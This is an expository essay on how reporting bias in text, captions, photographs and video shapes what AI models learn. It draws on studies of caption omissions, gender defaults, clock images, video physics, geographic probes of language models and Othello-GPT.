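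Some of the remaining errors occur because the model fails to retrieve facts it has learned. *Empty shelves or lost keys?* (Calderon and Yona, 2026) reports that the leading models have encoded nearly all the facts tested but have trouble recalling many of them. This fits the colour results, in which PaLM needed examples before it gave answers it had evidently learned. For such facts, a better question or more training in recall may help more than additional text.

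Models have more trouble with practical constraints that people leave unstated. *BrainBench* (Tang, 2026) contains 100 brainteasers, including one that asks whether to walk or drive to the lot when returning a rental car. The customer has to drive, because the car must get there too. Hardly anyone would write that down, but plenty of people write that short trips are better on foot. The best of the eight Claude and GPT models tested scored 80.3%, and the older GPT-4o scored 39.7%. Newer models are clearly better at this, but they differ from GPT-4o in how they were built as well as in size, so the improvement can't all be credited to scale. A model can correctly state that a rental car has to be returned and still fail to apply that fact to a question about walking.

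On one broader measure, size seems to help very little. Nguyen, Watts and Whiting (2025), in *Empirically evaluating commonsense intelligence in large language models with large-scale human judgments*, compared 35 models with 2,046 people. Because people disagree about what is common sense, they scored each model by how well its judgments matched the group's, rather than assuming that each question had one right answer. More than two thirds of the models scored below the median person, and some small open models did about as well as GPT-4 and GPT-5. A model could, however, lose points for being right about something that most people get wrong.

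The evidence is thinnest on how often things happen. Shwartz and Choi's comparison stopped at GPT-2, and a model that has learned that bananas are usually yellow may still be far off on how often planes crash. A current model will readily answer that people breathe more often than they murder. If someone asks it for a crime novel, it will mention murder more often than breathing, as a crime novel should. Gordon and Van Durme similarly argued that if we hear that John is a person, inferring that he probably has a job is more helpful than inferring that he has skin cells. The skew becomes a problem again when a researcher has a model write a thousand diaries and counts the events in them to find out how people live.

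## What pictures, captions and video leave out

A photograph of a banana shows its colour whether or not anybody mentions it. Models that train on pictures as well as text can therefore fill some of the gaps that reporting bias leaves, and they largely do so for colour. Black shoes and a black horse are visibly the same colour, so a model can learn "black" from captions that use the word and recognise it where captions don't, much as Misra and colleagues' program carried yellow over from a scooter to bananas. Kamath and colleagues argue that ideas such as "before" don't carry over so easily, and that a model needs many more captions to learn them, because the scene before a football match looks nothing like the scene before an exam.

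### Four things that captions omit

Kamath and colleagues used Grice's maxims to predict that people describing pictures would tend to leave out position, number, absence and time. Someone who photographs a cat and a dog will probably write "a cat and a dog". "A cat to the left of a dog" may be just as true, but it makes the reader wonder why the position matters and whose left the writer means. They expected people to leave out number because "six cats" takes more effort to write than "a group of cats" and few readers care about the difference. They expected people to leave out what is absent because someone describing a picture of a cat and a dog has no reason to write that there are no parrots. They expected the same for time. If a boy is throwing a ball, readers know that it will come down, and the writer may not know what else happened.

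To check these predictions, the researchers searched for keywords in LAION-2B, the English part of the LAION-5B collection. Many matches were irrelevant, such as "jeans under $25", so they read a sample of 100 matches of each type and used the share of relevant ones to estimate the true rate.

| What the caption expresses | Keywords | Captions with a keyword | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|---|---|
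| Position | "on top of", "under", "left of", "right of" | 0.3% | 0.1% |
| Number | "two" to "ten", "2" to "10" | 8.8% | 1.7% |
| Negation | "not", "n't" | 0.8% | 0.1% |
| Time | "before", "after" | 0.9% | 0.2% |

The word "black" alone appears in 3.2% of the captions. The keyword lists are short, so the search may have missed some cases. Even 0.1% of 2.3 billion captions is more than two million, so these ideas are rare in the record but not absent.

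### How models did on the four

Kamath and colleagues then tested models on pictures that each came with several captions, only one of them right. For position, each picture showed two household objects, one on, under, or to the left or right of the other. For number, the model had to count two to ten objects. For negation, every caption had a form like "a photo of a chair that is not red", and three of the four denied something visibly true. For time, the model had to decide whether a picture showed the moment before or after an event.

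OpenCLIP, in the table below, is an open version of CLIP, which matches pictures with captions. The other models produce text.

| Model | Position | Number | Negation | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Guessing | 25.0% | 11.1% | 25.0% | 50.0% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-B/32 (small) | 30.6% | 43.4% | 11.5% | 58.5% |
| OpenCLIP ViT-H/14 (large) | 26.0% | 60.0% | 13.2% | 59.0% |
| LLaVA-1.5 7B | 37.6% | 47.3% | 33.4% | 72.5% |
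| Qwen2-VL 7B | 98.3% | 85.8% | 56.1% | 84.0% |
| GPT-4o | 91.5% | 90.9% | 22.2% | 95.0% |
| OpenAI o1 | 97.6% | 88.2% | 64.7% | 97.0% |
| People | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

OpenCLIP scored below chance on negation because it matched captions to pictures without taking the word "not" into account. Given a picture of a red wooden chair, a model like this scores "not red" or "not wooden" above the correct "not blue", because the wrong captions name properties the chair has. OpenCLIP's counting scores may be too high, because the pictures in the counting test came from its training data.

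The researchers compared 32 OpenCLIP models to find out whether scale helps. The models differed in size, in the number of pairs in their training sets (80 million to 2 billion), and in how many pairs they processed during training. Errors on a standard object recognition test fell steeply as scale increased, but errors on position and time didn't fall. The error on negation stayed near 87%, and counting improved so slowly that matching human performance would take several orders of magnitude more computation.

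Captions translated into English from other languages didn't solve the problem either. Compared with a model trained without them, a model trained with them scored slightly better on negation, though still worse than guessing, and worse on everything else. On counting, it scored 23.3% rather than 43.4%. Kamath and colleagues conclude that speakers of all languages leave these things out. That seems likely, but counting the keywords in the translated captions would have given more direct evidence than a model's score.

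### Asking people for what they leave out

People will describe positions, numbers, absences and times if asked. Kamath and colleagues paid people to caption the same 100 photographs from COCO, a widely used collection, following one of four sets of instructions. Three sets came from existing datasets. COCO's instructions told people not to describe what might have happened in the past or future, while those for LLaVA-1.5 and PixMo asked for counts and positions. The researchers wrote the fourth set to ask for all four kinds of information.

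| Captions that expressed | COCO's instructions | LLaVA-1.5's | PixMo's | The researchers' own |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position | 8% | 17% | 21% | 14% |
| Number | 23% | 38% | 43% | 39% |
| Negation | 2% | 3% | 12% | 52% |
| Time | 2% | 0% | 1% | 44% |

The photographs were the same throughout, so the differences come from the instructions. This is good evidence that people leave negation and time out of captions by habit, not because they are hard to put into words. When the researchers kept COCO's instructions but required at least 50 words instead of eight, position and number became about twice as common, but none of the 50 captions they collected contained negation or time.

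The researchers couldn't afford to build a full training set this way. Instead, they further trained the 13-billion-parameter version of LLaVA-1.5 on about 26,000 examples, of which 39% involved counting, matching the proportion their instructions had produced. Its counting score rose from 49.8% to 54.4%. The same number of ordinary examples raised it only to 50.7%, so the extra counting examples added about four points. The counting examples came from an existing set of questions about pictures, so nobody has yet tested how much a model would learn from captions written to the new instructions.

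Having a model write the captions is cheaper, but the captions can contain errors. GPT-4 wrote much of LLaVA-1.5's training text, and many of its statements about number and position were wrong, such as "left of" for something on the right. Better instructions can't fix these errors if the captioning model can't count or locate objects accurately.

### Whether scale can help

*Scale Can't Overcome Pragmatics* claims more in its title than its curves show. All 32 models belong to one family, and their training does little to reward learning these words. An OpenCLIP model only has to match a picture to its own caption among the others in the batch. If the caption is "two dogs under a table", then "dogs" and "table" will usually be enough. A model that generates captions word by word also has to predict "two" and "under", so it might benefit more from scale. Kamath and colleagues also warn that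 scaling trends can break down at much larger scales.

Closed models from 2024 already did well on position, but GPT-4o scored below chance on negation. Among models with about seven billion parameters, Qwen2-VL scored 98.3% on position and LLaVA-1.5 scored 37.6%, so the number of parameters can't explain the difference. Better training data might, but the developers of Qwen2-VL did not publish all of theirs.

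Current models do better still on ordinary questions about space. In *FlowBench* (2026), a test of spatial reasoning, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra correctly answered 94.2% of questions about relative position in real scenes, compared with 87.2% for people. On questions about which things, or how many, were near something, it scored 85.6% and people scored 71.3%. People and models answered different subsets of the questions, and people still did better on simulated scenes. The researchers couldn't tell whether scale, data or something else was responsible.

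Harder visual tasks gave very different results. GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, solved 10.6% of the problems in *An Exam for Active Observers* (July 2026), while people solved 96.1%. On four tasks that involved counting things such as regions or connected shapes, it got 3 of 20 answers right. These tasks require looking over an image systematically, and it isn't clear that a model would learn to do this from captions with more numbers in them.

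*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on questions that are easy for people. One question, which combines counting with negation, is how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The five best models answered 96% to 98% of the questions correctly on a single try, but averaged 85.8% when they had to be right on every repeated attempt and close variant of a question. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped much less there than with text. The researchers built the test from questions that at least one model had already got wrong, so these models would presumably make fewer mistakes on an ordinary selection.

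The evidence on time is thinner. Elorian's *Introducing Humanity's Sixth Sense (HSS)* (2026) gives an example in which people look at a painted landscape and say which side a traveller with two dogs entered from. The intended answer is the bottom edge, found by following the path back. GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash and Claude Opus 5.5 all chose the lower left on each of three attempts. Their answer was wrong but close, and although Elorian picked the example to show a failure, the models had to work out something the picture doesn't show.

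The omissions are therefore not a fixed limit on what models can learn, at least for position. Developers may have overcome them by deliberately collecting the missing information, as Kamath and colleagues recommend, and scale may have contributed little.

### Unstated defaults

Caption writers also decide which facts about a person to mention. They may write "a male nurse" for a man but "a nurse" for a woman. Linguists call the version that needs no label unmarked and the other marked. *Prompt Revision as a Source of Cultural Bias in Text-to-Image Systems* (2026) describes how researchers have extended this idea from grammar to social groups.

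In 2022 Wolfe and Caliskan looked for such defaults in CLIP. According to *Neutral Prompts, Non-Neutral People* (2026), they found that CLIP tended to match white and male faces with the plain label "person", and other faces with labels that named their race or gender. *Social Perception of Faces in a Vision-Language Model* (2024) tested three collections of faces, checking whether "a photo of a person" fit each photograph better than a label that also named the person's race, such as "a photo of a white person". The plain label fit better for 51%, 54% and 33% of the white faces. In two of the collections, it did so significantly less often for the other groups tested.

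*Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* (2025) describes another 2022 study by Wolfe and Caliskan, which used photographs of people who had stated their own race. A question-answering model built on CLIP identified 97% of the white people as American but only 3% of the Asian people. Captions could produce this result if writers call white Americans "people" or "Americans" and use more specific terms for other Americans, though the 2025 paper's description of the study doesn't trace the result to particular captions.

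Seshadri, Singh and Elazar (2023), in *The Bias Amplification Paradox in Text-to-Image Generation*, did go back to the captions. They studied Stable Diffusion, an image generator that had trained on LAION, and 62 occupations. Captions stated the gender of 68% of the female mechanics but only 30% of the male ones. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that 10% of the mechanics in the pictures are women. Captions then leave out gender for 32% of the women and 70% of the men, so women make up only about 5% of the mechanics whose captions don't mention it:

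$$\frac{0.10\times 0.32}{0.10\times 0.32+0.90\times 0.70}\approx 0.05$$

A model that learns to draw "a mechanic" from those captions will produce an even smaller share of women than the full set of pictures contains. Seshadri and colleagues measured this for engineers. Women made up about 25% of the engineers in the training images, but only 10% of those whose captions didn't state a gender. When asked for an engineer, the model also produced women 10% of the time.

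Researchers had taken gaps like this as a sign that models amplify the bias in their training data. The usual measure compares how far the generated images and the training images are from an even split. If $G$ is the percentage of women in the generated images and $T$ the percentage in the training images, amplification is

$$|G-50|-|T-50|$$

For engineers this gives $40-25=15$ points when $T$ includes all the training images, but $40-40=0$ when it includes only images whose captions, like the prompt, don't mention gender. The measured amplification averaged 12.57 points over all occupations and prompts. It fell to 8.66 when the researchers excluded captions that stated a gender, and to 4.35 when they also chose captions worded like the prompts.

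So the model was copying its captions fairly accurately, and most of the apparent amplification came from comparing its pictures with the wrong captions. That doesn't make the pictures any fairer, because someone who asks for an engineer doesn't mean only the kind whose gender a caption writer would leave out. It also suggests that a developer could add thousands of pictures captioned "female engineer" and the model might still draw mostly men when asked for "an engineer".

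### What people photograph

People's choices about what to photograph and how to arrange it skew the record before anyone writes a caption. Advertisers, for instance, usually set watches to 10:10, which made viewers respond more positively in one psychological experiment.

In *It's Always 10:10*, Cazzaniga (2026) asked 52 image generators for pictures of three clocks without naming a time. About 72% of the dials showed roughly 10:10, although a working clock is that close to 10:10 only about 1% of the time. Some of the prompts asked for a product photograph, where a watch set to 10:10 is a reasonable choice. Asking for another time is a more telling test.

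Earlier generators often failed to follow such requests. *Continuous Angular Control in Text-to-Image Generation via Geometric Token Encoding* (2026) asked for a variety of times and found 10:10 in 48% of the readable clocks from Flux.2, 47% of those from Gemini Nano Banana and 33.7% of those from Stable Diffusion 3.5. Cazzaniga asked 20 current generators for clocks showing 2:35, 6:50 and 11:20, and all three clocks were right in 34% of the images. Describing each hand's position in words did no better (30%), but attaching a simple drawing of the dials raised the figure to 75%.

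The average hides large differences between generators. The table shows four of them, each tested on a second platform.

| Generator | Dials at 10:10 with no time requested | Images correct when the prompt gave the times | Images correct with a drawing as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 2.5 Sunburst | 8 of 54 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Seedream 5 Pro | 46 of 54 | 18 of 18 | 18 of 18 |
| Ideogram 4.5 | 2 of 54 | 0 of 18 | 17 of 18 |
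| Flux.3 | 53 of 54 | 0 of 18 | 8 of 18 |

Seedream usually drew clocks showing 10:10 when the prompt gave no time, yet it drew every requested time correctly. Its training pictures presumably gave it that default, but the default didn't stop it from learning how clocks work. Ideogram had almost no such default and still couldn't turn a written time into the correct hand angles. A generator's most common output is therefore poor evidence of what it can draw.

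In an earlier trial, some generators printed the requested time on the dial, for example in the date window, but left the hands at 10:10. They used the time from the request but didn't connect the digits with the positions of the hands. Cazzaniga cautions that AI models read nearly all the dials, and that the study didn't trace the 10:10 setting to particular training pictures.

Full wine glasses are also rare in pictures, because people seldom fill a glass to the brim and seldom photograph it when they do. Liverpool Hope University's *In vino veritas est intelligentiae artificialis?* reports that image generators asked for a full glass used to return a half-filled one every time. According to *Why Can't ChatGPT*, a post on OpenAI's user forum, the older DALL-E had this problem and the company's next image model did not. But in *Follow Up*, a user of Google's newer Nano Banana 2 found that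 it still left some space at the top, and had to write a second prompt specifying how high the wine should reach.

These are anecdotes, and "full" is less exact than "2:35". A full glass of wine served by a waiter isn't filled to the brim, so a generator that leaves some space may be drawing what people usually mean by the word.

### What video teaches

A video records where things are, how many there are and the order of events, even if nobody mentions them. A model that learns to predict the next frames might therefore learn the laws of motion, which captions leave out. Or it might learn what usually happens in the scenes people film.

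Kang, Yue and colleagues (2024), in *How Far is Video Generation from World Model*, made their training videos with a simulator, so they knew exactly what the models had seen. The simplest videos showed a ball moving at constant speed, two balls colliding, or a ball falling under gravity. The models saw three frames and had to generate the rest. For a ball at constant speed, the error of the largest model in the main comparison fell to 0.012 within the range of sizes and speeds used in training. The measuring method itself accounted for an error of about 0.010. Outside the training range, the model's error was 0.427, and neither more data nor larger models reliably reduced such errors.

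The mistakes suggest that the models were imitating the most similar training example. After training on fast balls moving in both directions, a model could make a slow ball reverse direction. After training on red balls and blue squares, a model could turn a red square into a ball, because it gave more weight to colour than to shape.

Scale helped when the new situation combined familiar parts. In another experiment, each scene contained four of eight kinds of object, which allowed 70 combinations. The researchers tested the models on ten combinations left out of training. As the training set grew from 600,000 videos to 6 million, the share of generated videos that looked physically wrong fell from 67% to 10%. The number of combinations in training also grew, from 6 to 60, so variety may have mattered as much as quantity.

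A speed that never appears in training has a recording rate of zero, and these models couldn't predict what would happen at such a speed from the speeds that did appear. But they had at most 456 million parameters and were trained only on simple shapes, so the result may not apply to large models trained on varied real-world footage.

Researchers test those models with experiments whose outcomes they already know. Physics-IQ uses films of 66 real experiments, with each set-up recorded twice. A model is given the start of a film and generates the next five seconds. A program then compares the movement in the generated video with the movement in the real one, allowing for how much the two recordings differ. The original study found little relation between how realistic a model's videos looked and how well they matched the physics.

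Flaws in the test caused some of the models' poor results. In *Physics-IQ Verified*, Rädsch, Asano and colleagues (2026) found unclear or mistaken prompts for 69 of the 198 test videos, and irrelevant movements that affected the scoring in 59. After they corrected these flaws and changed the scoring, Wan 2.2 dropped from first to third among six models. Clearer prompts improved the results of every model except Wan 2.2. The researchers also worded every instruction without negation, which many models handle badly.

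Gao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *World Models' Last Exam in Physics*, check generated videos against physical laws directly, with no film for comparison. For example, if someone throws a ball at 45 degrees with speed $v$ and it lands at the height it started from, then without air resistance its greatest height $H$ and the distance $R$ it travels are

$$H=\frac{v^2}{4g},\qquad R=\frac{v^2}{g}$$

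Here $g$ is the acceleration due to gravity. The height should be a quarter of the distance at any speed, so a program can check this in pixels without knowing the scale of the scene. Eight video models made 1,280 videos for 40 such tasks, and the best model scored 57.76 out of 100. This score isn't the percentage of laws its videos followed, because part of it was for consistency alone, and a video in which objects vanished or changed too much lost all its credit for physics.

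In tests that rely on an AI judge, video models do worst on physics. In *Physics Question Scene Graph* (2026), Sora 2 and Veo 3 scored 0.95 and 0.98 for showing the right objects, but 0.69 and 0.68 for physics. Errors by the judge may account for some of the gap. Gao and colleagues point out that GPT-5.5 correctly answered 88.4% of that benchmark's questions about objects but only 64.6% of those about physics.

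This evidence shows that video models make many physical mistakes, but not that skewed footage causes them. People film falling balls far more often than pendulums of equal length with different weights, so a model that had learned only typical scenes should do much worse on the pendulums. To test this, researchers would need to know how often each kind of event appears in the training videos, as Kang and colleagues knew for their simulations.

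A correct video can also be misleading. *A Mechanistic View on Video Generation as World Models* (2026) points out that if a prompt mentions an apple falling, nobody can tell whether the model predicted the fall or just followed the description. Rädsch and colleagues therefore wrote prompts that describe how an event starts but not how it ends. One describes a tennis ball rolling out of a pipe towards a rubber duck, leaving the model to predict what happens to the duck.

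## Do the maps found inside models follow the earth or the text?

A video or a chatbot's answer is only indirect evidence of what a model has learned, because the output also depends on the prompt. Researchers can instead examine the numbers inside a model while it processes a word. If a model trained only on text contained a map of the earth, that would seem like strong evidence that it had learned about the world the text describes.

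### Reading coordinates from a model

When a language model processes the word "Lagos", each of its layers produces a list of several thousand numbers. A linear probe estimates the city's latitude by multiplying each of these numbers by a weight and adding up the results. To choose the weights, researchers take many places whose latitudes they know. Write $y_i$ for the latitude of place $i$, and $a_{ik}$ for the $k$th number that the model produces for its name. The researchers then find the weights $w_k$ that make this total as small as possible:

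$$\sum_i\Big(y_i-\sum_k w_k\,a_{ik}\Big)^2+\lambda\sum_k w_k^2$$

The first part is the squared error of the estimates. The second part penalises large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise the places, and $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. The researchers then test the probe on places they left out when fitting it. A probe this simple can do only a little computation, so if it succeeds, the model's numbers must already contain the information in an accessible form.

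Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, trained probes on Meta's Llama-2 models and on Pythia, a family of smaller research models. Some probes estimated latitude and longitude, and others estimated dates, such as the year a historical figure died. The table gives the probes' $R^2$ on names they had not seen. A perfect probe scores 1, and one that predicts the average value for every name scores 0.

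| What the probe estimated | Names | Llama-2, 7 billion parameters | Llama-2, 70 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Location of places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.881 | 0.911 |
| Location of places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.799 | 0.864 |
| Location of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.219 | 0.359 |
| Death year of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.785 | 0.835 |
| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.788 | 0.885 |
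| Date of New York Times headlines | 28,389 | 0.564 | 0.746 |

The fit improved with model size. That may explain why *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) had found little more geographic information in the models of the time than in Word2Vec, an older method that learns from which words appear near each other.

Gurnee and Tegmark also found individual artificial neurons that tracked dates. When they fixed one at different values, the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared changed. They concluded that the models have the "basic ingredients of a world model", though they did not claim to have found a model of cause and effect.

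The names used in the tests came from the record too. A place made the worldwide list only if its English Wikipedia article had at least 5,000 views in three years, and the historical figures were roughly the 350 most famous people who died in each decade. Like Cyc's database, such a list leaves out the farmhand who died in 1850. The high scores are therefore for the places and people that are written about most.

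### Maps from newspapers and from Tolkien

Much simpler methods also find maps in text. Louwerse and Zwaan (2009), in *Language Encodes Geographical Information*, compared the contexts in which three newspapers mentioned 50 large American cities. A program then placed cities with similar contexts close together on a flat sheet, without being given their coordinates. Positions on the sheet still correlated with longitude at 0.29 to 0.61 and with latitude at 0.32 to 0.44, depending on the newspaper. The method works because people tend to mention neighbouring cities together.

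These maps were rough. When 28 students in Memphis marked the same cities on a blank sheet, their average positions correlated with the true ones at 0.81 for longitude and 0.83 for latitude. The text-based method also can't determine which end of the map is north, because a mirror image would fit the text equally well. A probe avoids this problem only because researchers first train it on the true coordinates of thousands of other places.

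Louwerse and Benesh (2012), in *Representing Spatial Structure Through Maps and Language*, found that the number of times Tolkien mentioned cities together in *The Hobbit* and *The Lord of the Rings* predicted their longitude and latitude in Middle-earth.

Text about an invented place like Middle-earth can also yield a map, so finding a map in text doesn't by itself show any connection with a real place. It shows that the text was spatially consistent. Tolkien kept his cities in the same places from one chapter to the next, and newspapers are consistent because real cities don't move. To learn about the earth from such a map, we also need to know that the writers were right about the earth. Many seventeenth-century European maps showed California as an island, and a model trained on the books of that time might contain a clear map with a sea between California and the mainland.

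### Distortions in the map

Even today, people write far more about some regions than about others. Godey, de la Clergerie and Sagot (2024), in *On the Scaling Laws of Geographical Representation in Language Models*, probed several families of models with nearly the same worldwide list of places that Gurnee and Tegmark used. Within the Pythia family, larger models were more accurate on every continent, but their errors were more unequal between countries.

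The gap in error between two countries can shrink in kilometres while growing as a ratio. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the typical error falls from 1,000 to 200 kilometres in France and from 2,000 to 600 in Chad. The gap shrinks from 1,000 to 400 kilometres, but the error in Chad goes from two times the error in France to three times the error in France.

Godey and colleagues looked for a cause by counting country names in a sample of the Pile, the text that Pythia was trained on. Errors tended to be smaller in countries that the sample mentioned more often, but the relationship was mild. A place's population made no clear difference. Some of the inequality may come from the probes, because the list of places leans towards English-speaking countries and a probe is likely to be most accurate where it has had the most examples.

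*Evaluation of geographical distortions in language models* (Decoupes, Interdonato and colleagues, 2024) measures, without a probe, how much a model's numbers for two cities differ and how closely this difference follows the distance between the cities. The table gives the $R^2$ for the 50 most populous cities on each continent. Ada is an OpenAI model that turns text into lists of numbers for uses such as search. GeoLM is a version of BERT trained on sentences about which places are near each other.

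| Model | Europe | Asia | North America | South America | Africa | Oceania |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.25 | 0.09 | 0.08 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.03 |
| GeoLM | 0.37 | 0.32 | 0.17 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Llama 3 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.08 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Ada | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.17 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.17 |

These low figures don't contradict Gurnee and Tegmark's high ones, because a model's numbers for a city also reflect things like its language, industries and football clubs, which a probe can learn to ignore. GeoLM followed distances in Asia much better than BERT did, which suggests that changing the text changes the map.

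Decoupes and colleagues also report that models place African cities closer to Western cities than to their own neighbours. They suggest that writers seldom mention neighbouring African cities together and more often mention them with foreign ones, but they did not count such mentions. The way BERT splits up names may also contribute. Its vocabulary includes "London" and "Paris" but not "Ouagadougou", so it breaks that name into fragments, and the researchers averaged the numbers for the fragments.

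The finding that models place cities in Oceania too close to the rest of the world is weaker. It relies on an index that divides a city's average distance from other cities inside the model by its average distance on the globe, after adding 1 to each. A remote continent would score low on this index even if a model placed all cities equally far apart. Oceania's score was about a fifth below Europe's in all eight models compared, which suggests that the index mostly measures how remote Oceania is.

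### How often a fact appears in the text

The amount of text about a fact also affects how a model stores it. Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*, studied 24 kinds of fact, such as which instrument a musician plays. For some kinds, a single linear rule roughly converts a model's numbers for any musician into its numbers for the right instrument. The researchers tested each rule by using it to edit the model. An edit succeeded if, for example, the model then answered "guitar" instead of "trumpet" when asked what Miles Davis played.

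They also counted how often the two halves of each fact, such as "Miles Davis" and "trumpet", appeared together in the training text. When the average count for a kind of fact was above a threshold, the edits worked more than 90% of the time on average. The threshold was about 1,000 joint appearances for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J (6 billion parameters), and 4,000 for the smaller OLMo-1B. It didn't matter whether a model reached the threshold early or late in training.

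Stars and their constellations appeared together only about 21 times on average, and edits to these facts worked 44% of the time. Yet OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84% of the stars when its prompt included a few examples. A researcher who looked only for simple linear rules would have missed much of what the model could answer correctly.

Merullo and colleagues also used how well these rules worked in OLMo-7B to train a program that estimates how often names appeared in the model's training text. When they applied the program to GPT-J, 65% of its estimates were within a factor of ten of the true count, compared with 31% for guessing the average. Individual estimates could be far off. Princess Diana's name appeared 27,094 times, but the program estimated 5,826 when it used the fact that she was Prince William's mother and 131 when it used the same fact about Prince Harry. Still,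 the results show that a model's internal structure carries some information about how much people wrote about a subject, as well as about the subject itself.

Co-occurrence can also explain the shape of the maps. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues (2026), in *Symmetry in language statistics shapes the geometry of model representations*, began with simple models that learn a list of numbers for each word from how often pairs of words appear together. In Wikipedia, how strongly two months attract each other depends mainly on how far apart they are in the year. The researchers proved that under this condition the numbers for the months must rise and fall in waves. For month $t$, the two strongest components are, apart from their scale,

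$$\left(\cos\frac{2\pi t}{12},\ \sin\frac{2\pi t}{12}\right)$$

This arranges the months in a circle, with January opposite July. Historical years don't repeat in a cycle, so they form an open curve, and places form a curved sheet. A linear probe can recover a date or a latitude from such shapes because a weighted sum of slow and fast waves can approximate a straight line.

The proof covers only the simple models, but Karkada and colleagues found similar shapes in large language models. For the 48 contiguous American states, a calculation based only on the distances between them reproduced the main patterns inside a large model.

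Statistics about pairs of words are enough to produce the map, which seems to support the position that models learn only the record. But when Karkada and colleagues deleted all the information about how often any two months appear together, the simple model still arranged the months in the right order around a circle. Words such as "ski" and "hurricane" also vary with the time of year, and a handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to rebuild the circle. The researchers attribute this to a latent variable, a hidden cause that affects many words at once. Here that cause is the season, which is part of the world.

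The result may not extend to every map. A controlled experiment in *Reconstructing Maps from Text* found that the models it tested could infer a map only if the text mentioned the places together. Real gaps in the record also differ from this deletion, which left mentions of skiing and hurricanes in place. If few people write about a region, its rivers, crops and festivals will be missing from the record along with its towns.

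### A map learned without travelling

Someone who thinks that models learn the world can accept all of this. Most people who know that Lagos is south of Paris learned it from teachers, atlases and the news, not by measuring latitudes, and many have visited neither city. We still call it knowledge because it is true and came, through however many steps, from people who had been there. Louwerse and Benesh found that people who had read Tolkien and people who had memorised a map of Middle-earth placed its cities in very similar positions, so people can also learn much of what a map shows from text. On this view, a model's map of the earth differs from its map of Middle-earth because the text about the earth draws on what surveyors, pilots and lorry drivers observed, rather than on what a novelist invented.

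This is a good reply for the places that the map gets right. Knowledge also doesn't require a perfectly fair source, since people's knowledge is skewed too. Louwerse and Zwaan asked the Memphis students to estimate the populations of the 50 cities. Their estimates correlated at 0.51 with the official figures, but at 0.67 to 0.69 with how often each newspaper mentioned the cities. But a person who gets a city's position wrong can discover the mistake by going there, whereas a model trained only on text can only compare documents with each other.

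### Reading a probe result

Gurnee and Tegmark note that the map they found could come from the probe rather than the model. A model might represent only which country each place is in, and the probe could still produce a convincing map by learning each country's latitude and longitude from the true coordinates it is trained on. To check, they trained probes with one country left out at a time. The average error of the largest model's probes for the missing country rose from 0.071 to 0.164, where random guessing scores 0.5. The probes generally put the country in the right direction but the wrong position. Gurnee and Tegmark regard this as weak evidence that the model has its own coordinates, which the probe learns to convert into latitude and longitude.

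The names may also help a probe, since the spelling of "Novosibirsk" suggests Russia. A good fit doesn't show that the model uses the information either, which is why the experiment with the date neuron matters. Even a model that contains the right map can give wrong answers. In *Determinants of Geographic Information Quality in Large Language Models*, Decoupes and Guille (2026) asked models for the coordinates of the 1,000 most populous towns in France. The best model was off by 87 kilometres on average. Some Llama and Mistral models left out the minus sign that marks longitudes west of Greenwich, which placed towns in Brittany east of the meridian. The mistake grew with a town's distance from the meridian, so these models evidently contained some information about where the towns were.

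For most places, the text matches the earth, so a correct map can't show which one the model has followed. Places that people commonly get wrong are more informative. Louwerse and Zwaan describe an experiment in which people wrongly judged San Diego, in California, to be further west than Reno, in Nevada. Reno is further west, although most of Nevada lies east of California. A model that placed Reno correctly couldn't be relying on the general positions of the two states, but its training text might well have included a geography quiz with the answer.

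## Game and street-map experiments in which the record is controlled

If a model places Reno west of San Diego, it may have worked this out or read the answer in a quiz, and outsiders can rarely search its training text to find out. Board games and street grids avoid this problem. A researcher knows the rules of a game exactly, can generate millions of examples, and can decide which ones the model sees. The researcher therefore sets the recording rate of every move and doesn't have to guess it.

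### Othello from tournament games and from random ones

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on an eight-by-eight board. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's discs, and the trapped discs change colour. The legal moves therefore depend on the colours of discs across the board, some of which change with every move.

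Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022), in *Emergent World Representations*, trained a small language model called Othello-GPT on lists of Othello moves. Its input consisted only of labels for the 60 squares where players can place discs, with no board or rules. They trained one version on about 110,000 tournament games, in which experts were trying to win, and another on 20 million games of random legal moves. On new games, the tournament version's top prediction was illegal 5.17% of the time and the random version's 0.01%, compared with 93.29% for an untrained model.

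The researchers also trained a version on random games that never began with C5, one of the four possible opening moves. A quarter of all possible games therefore had a recording rate of zero, yet the model's top prediction was illegal only 0.02% of the time. In the earlier example, a rate of zero made brown bananas impossible to count. Here, the missing games followed the same rules as the others, so the model could learn the rules from the games it saw. Other games also reach some of the same boards through a different order of moves, so not every board in the missing games was new to the model.

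To look for a representation of the board inside the model, Li and colleagues trained probes to classify each square as black, white or empty. A probe slightly more complex than a linear one misclassified about 1.7% of squares at best for the random version, 9.4% for the tournament version and 25.4% for an untrained model. Linear probes were wrong more than 20% of the time. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, later found that linear probes do work when trained to identify the discs of the player about to move instead of black and white discs, so the information had already been there in a simple form.

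The best evidence that the model uses this board comes from editing it. Li and colleagues altered the model's internal activity until the probe showed a different state for one square, then compared the model's predicted moves with the legal moves on the altered board. Across 1,000 positions, the average number of wrong or missing moves was 0.12, compared with 2.68 if the predictions had not changed. On another 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06 instead of 2.59. The model was therefore applying the rules to boards that no record of legal games could contain.

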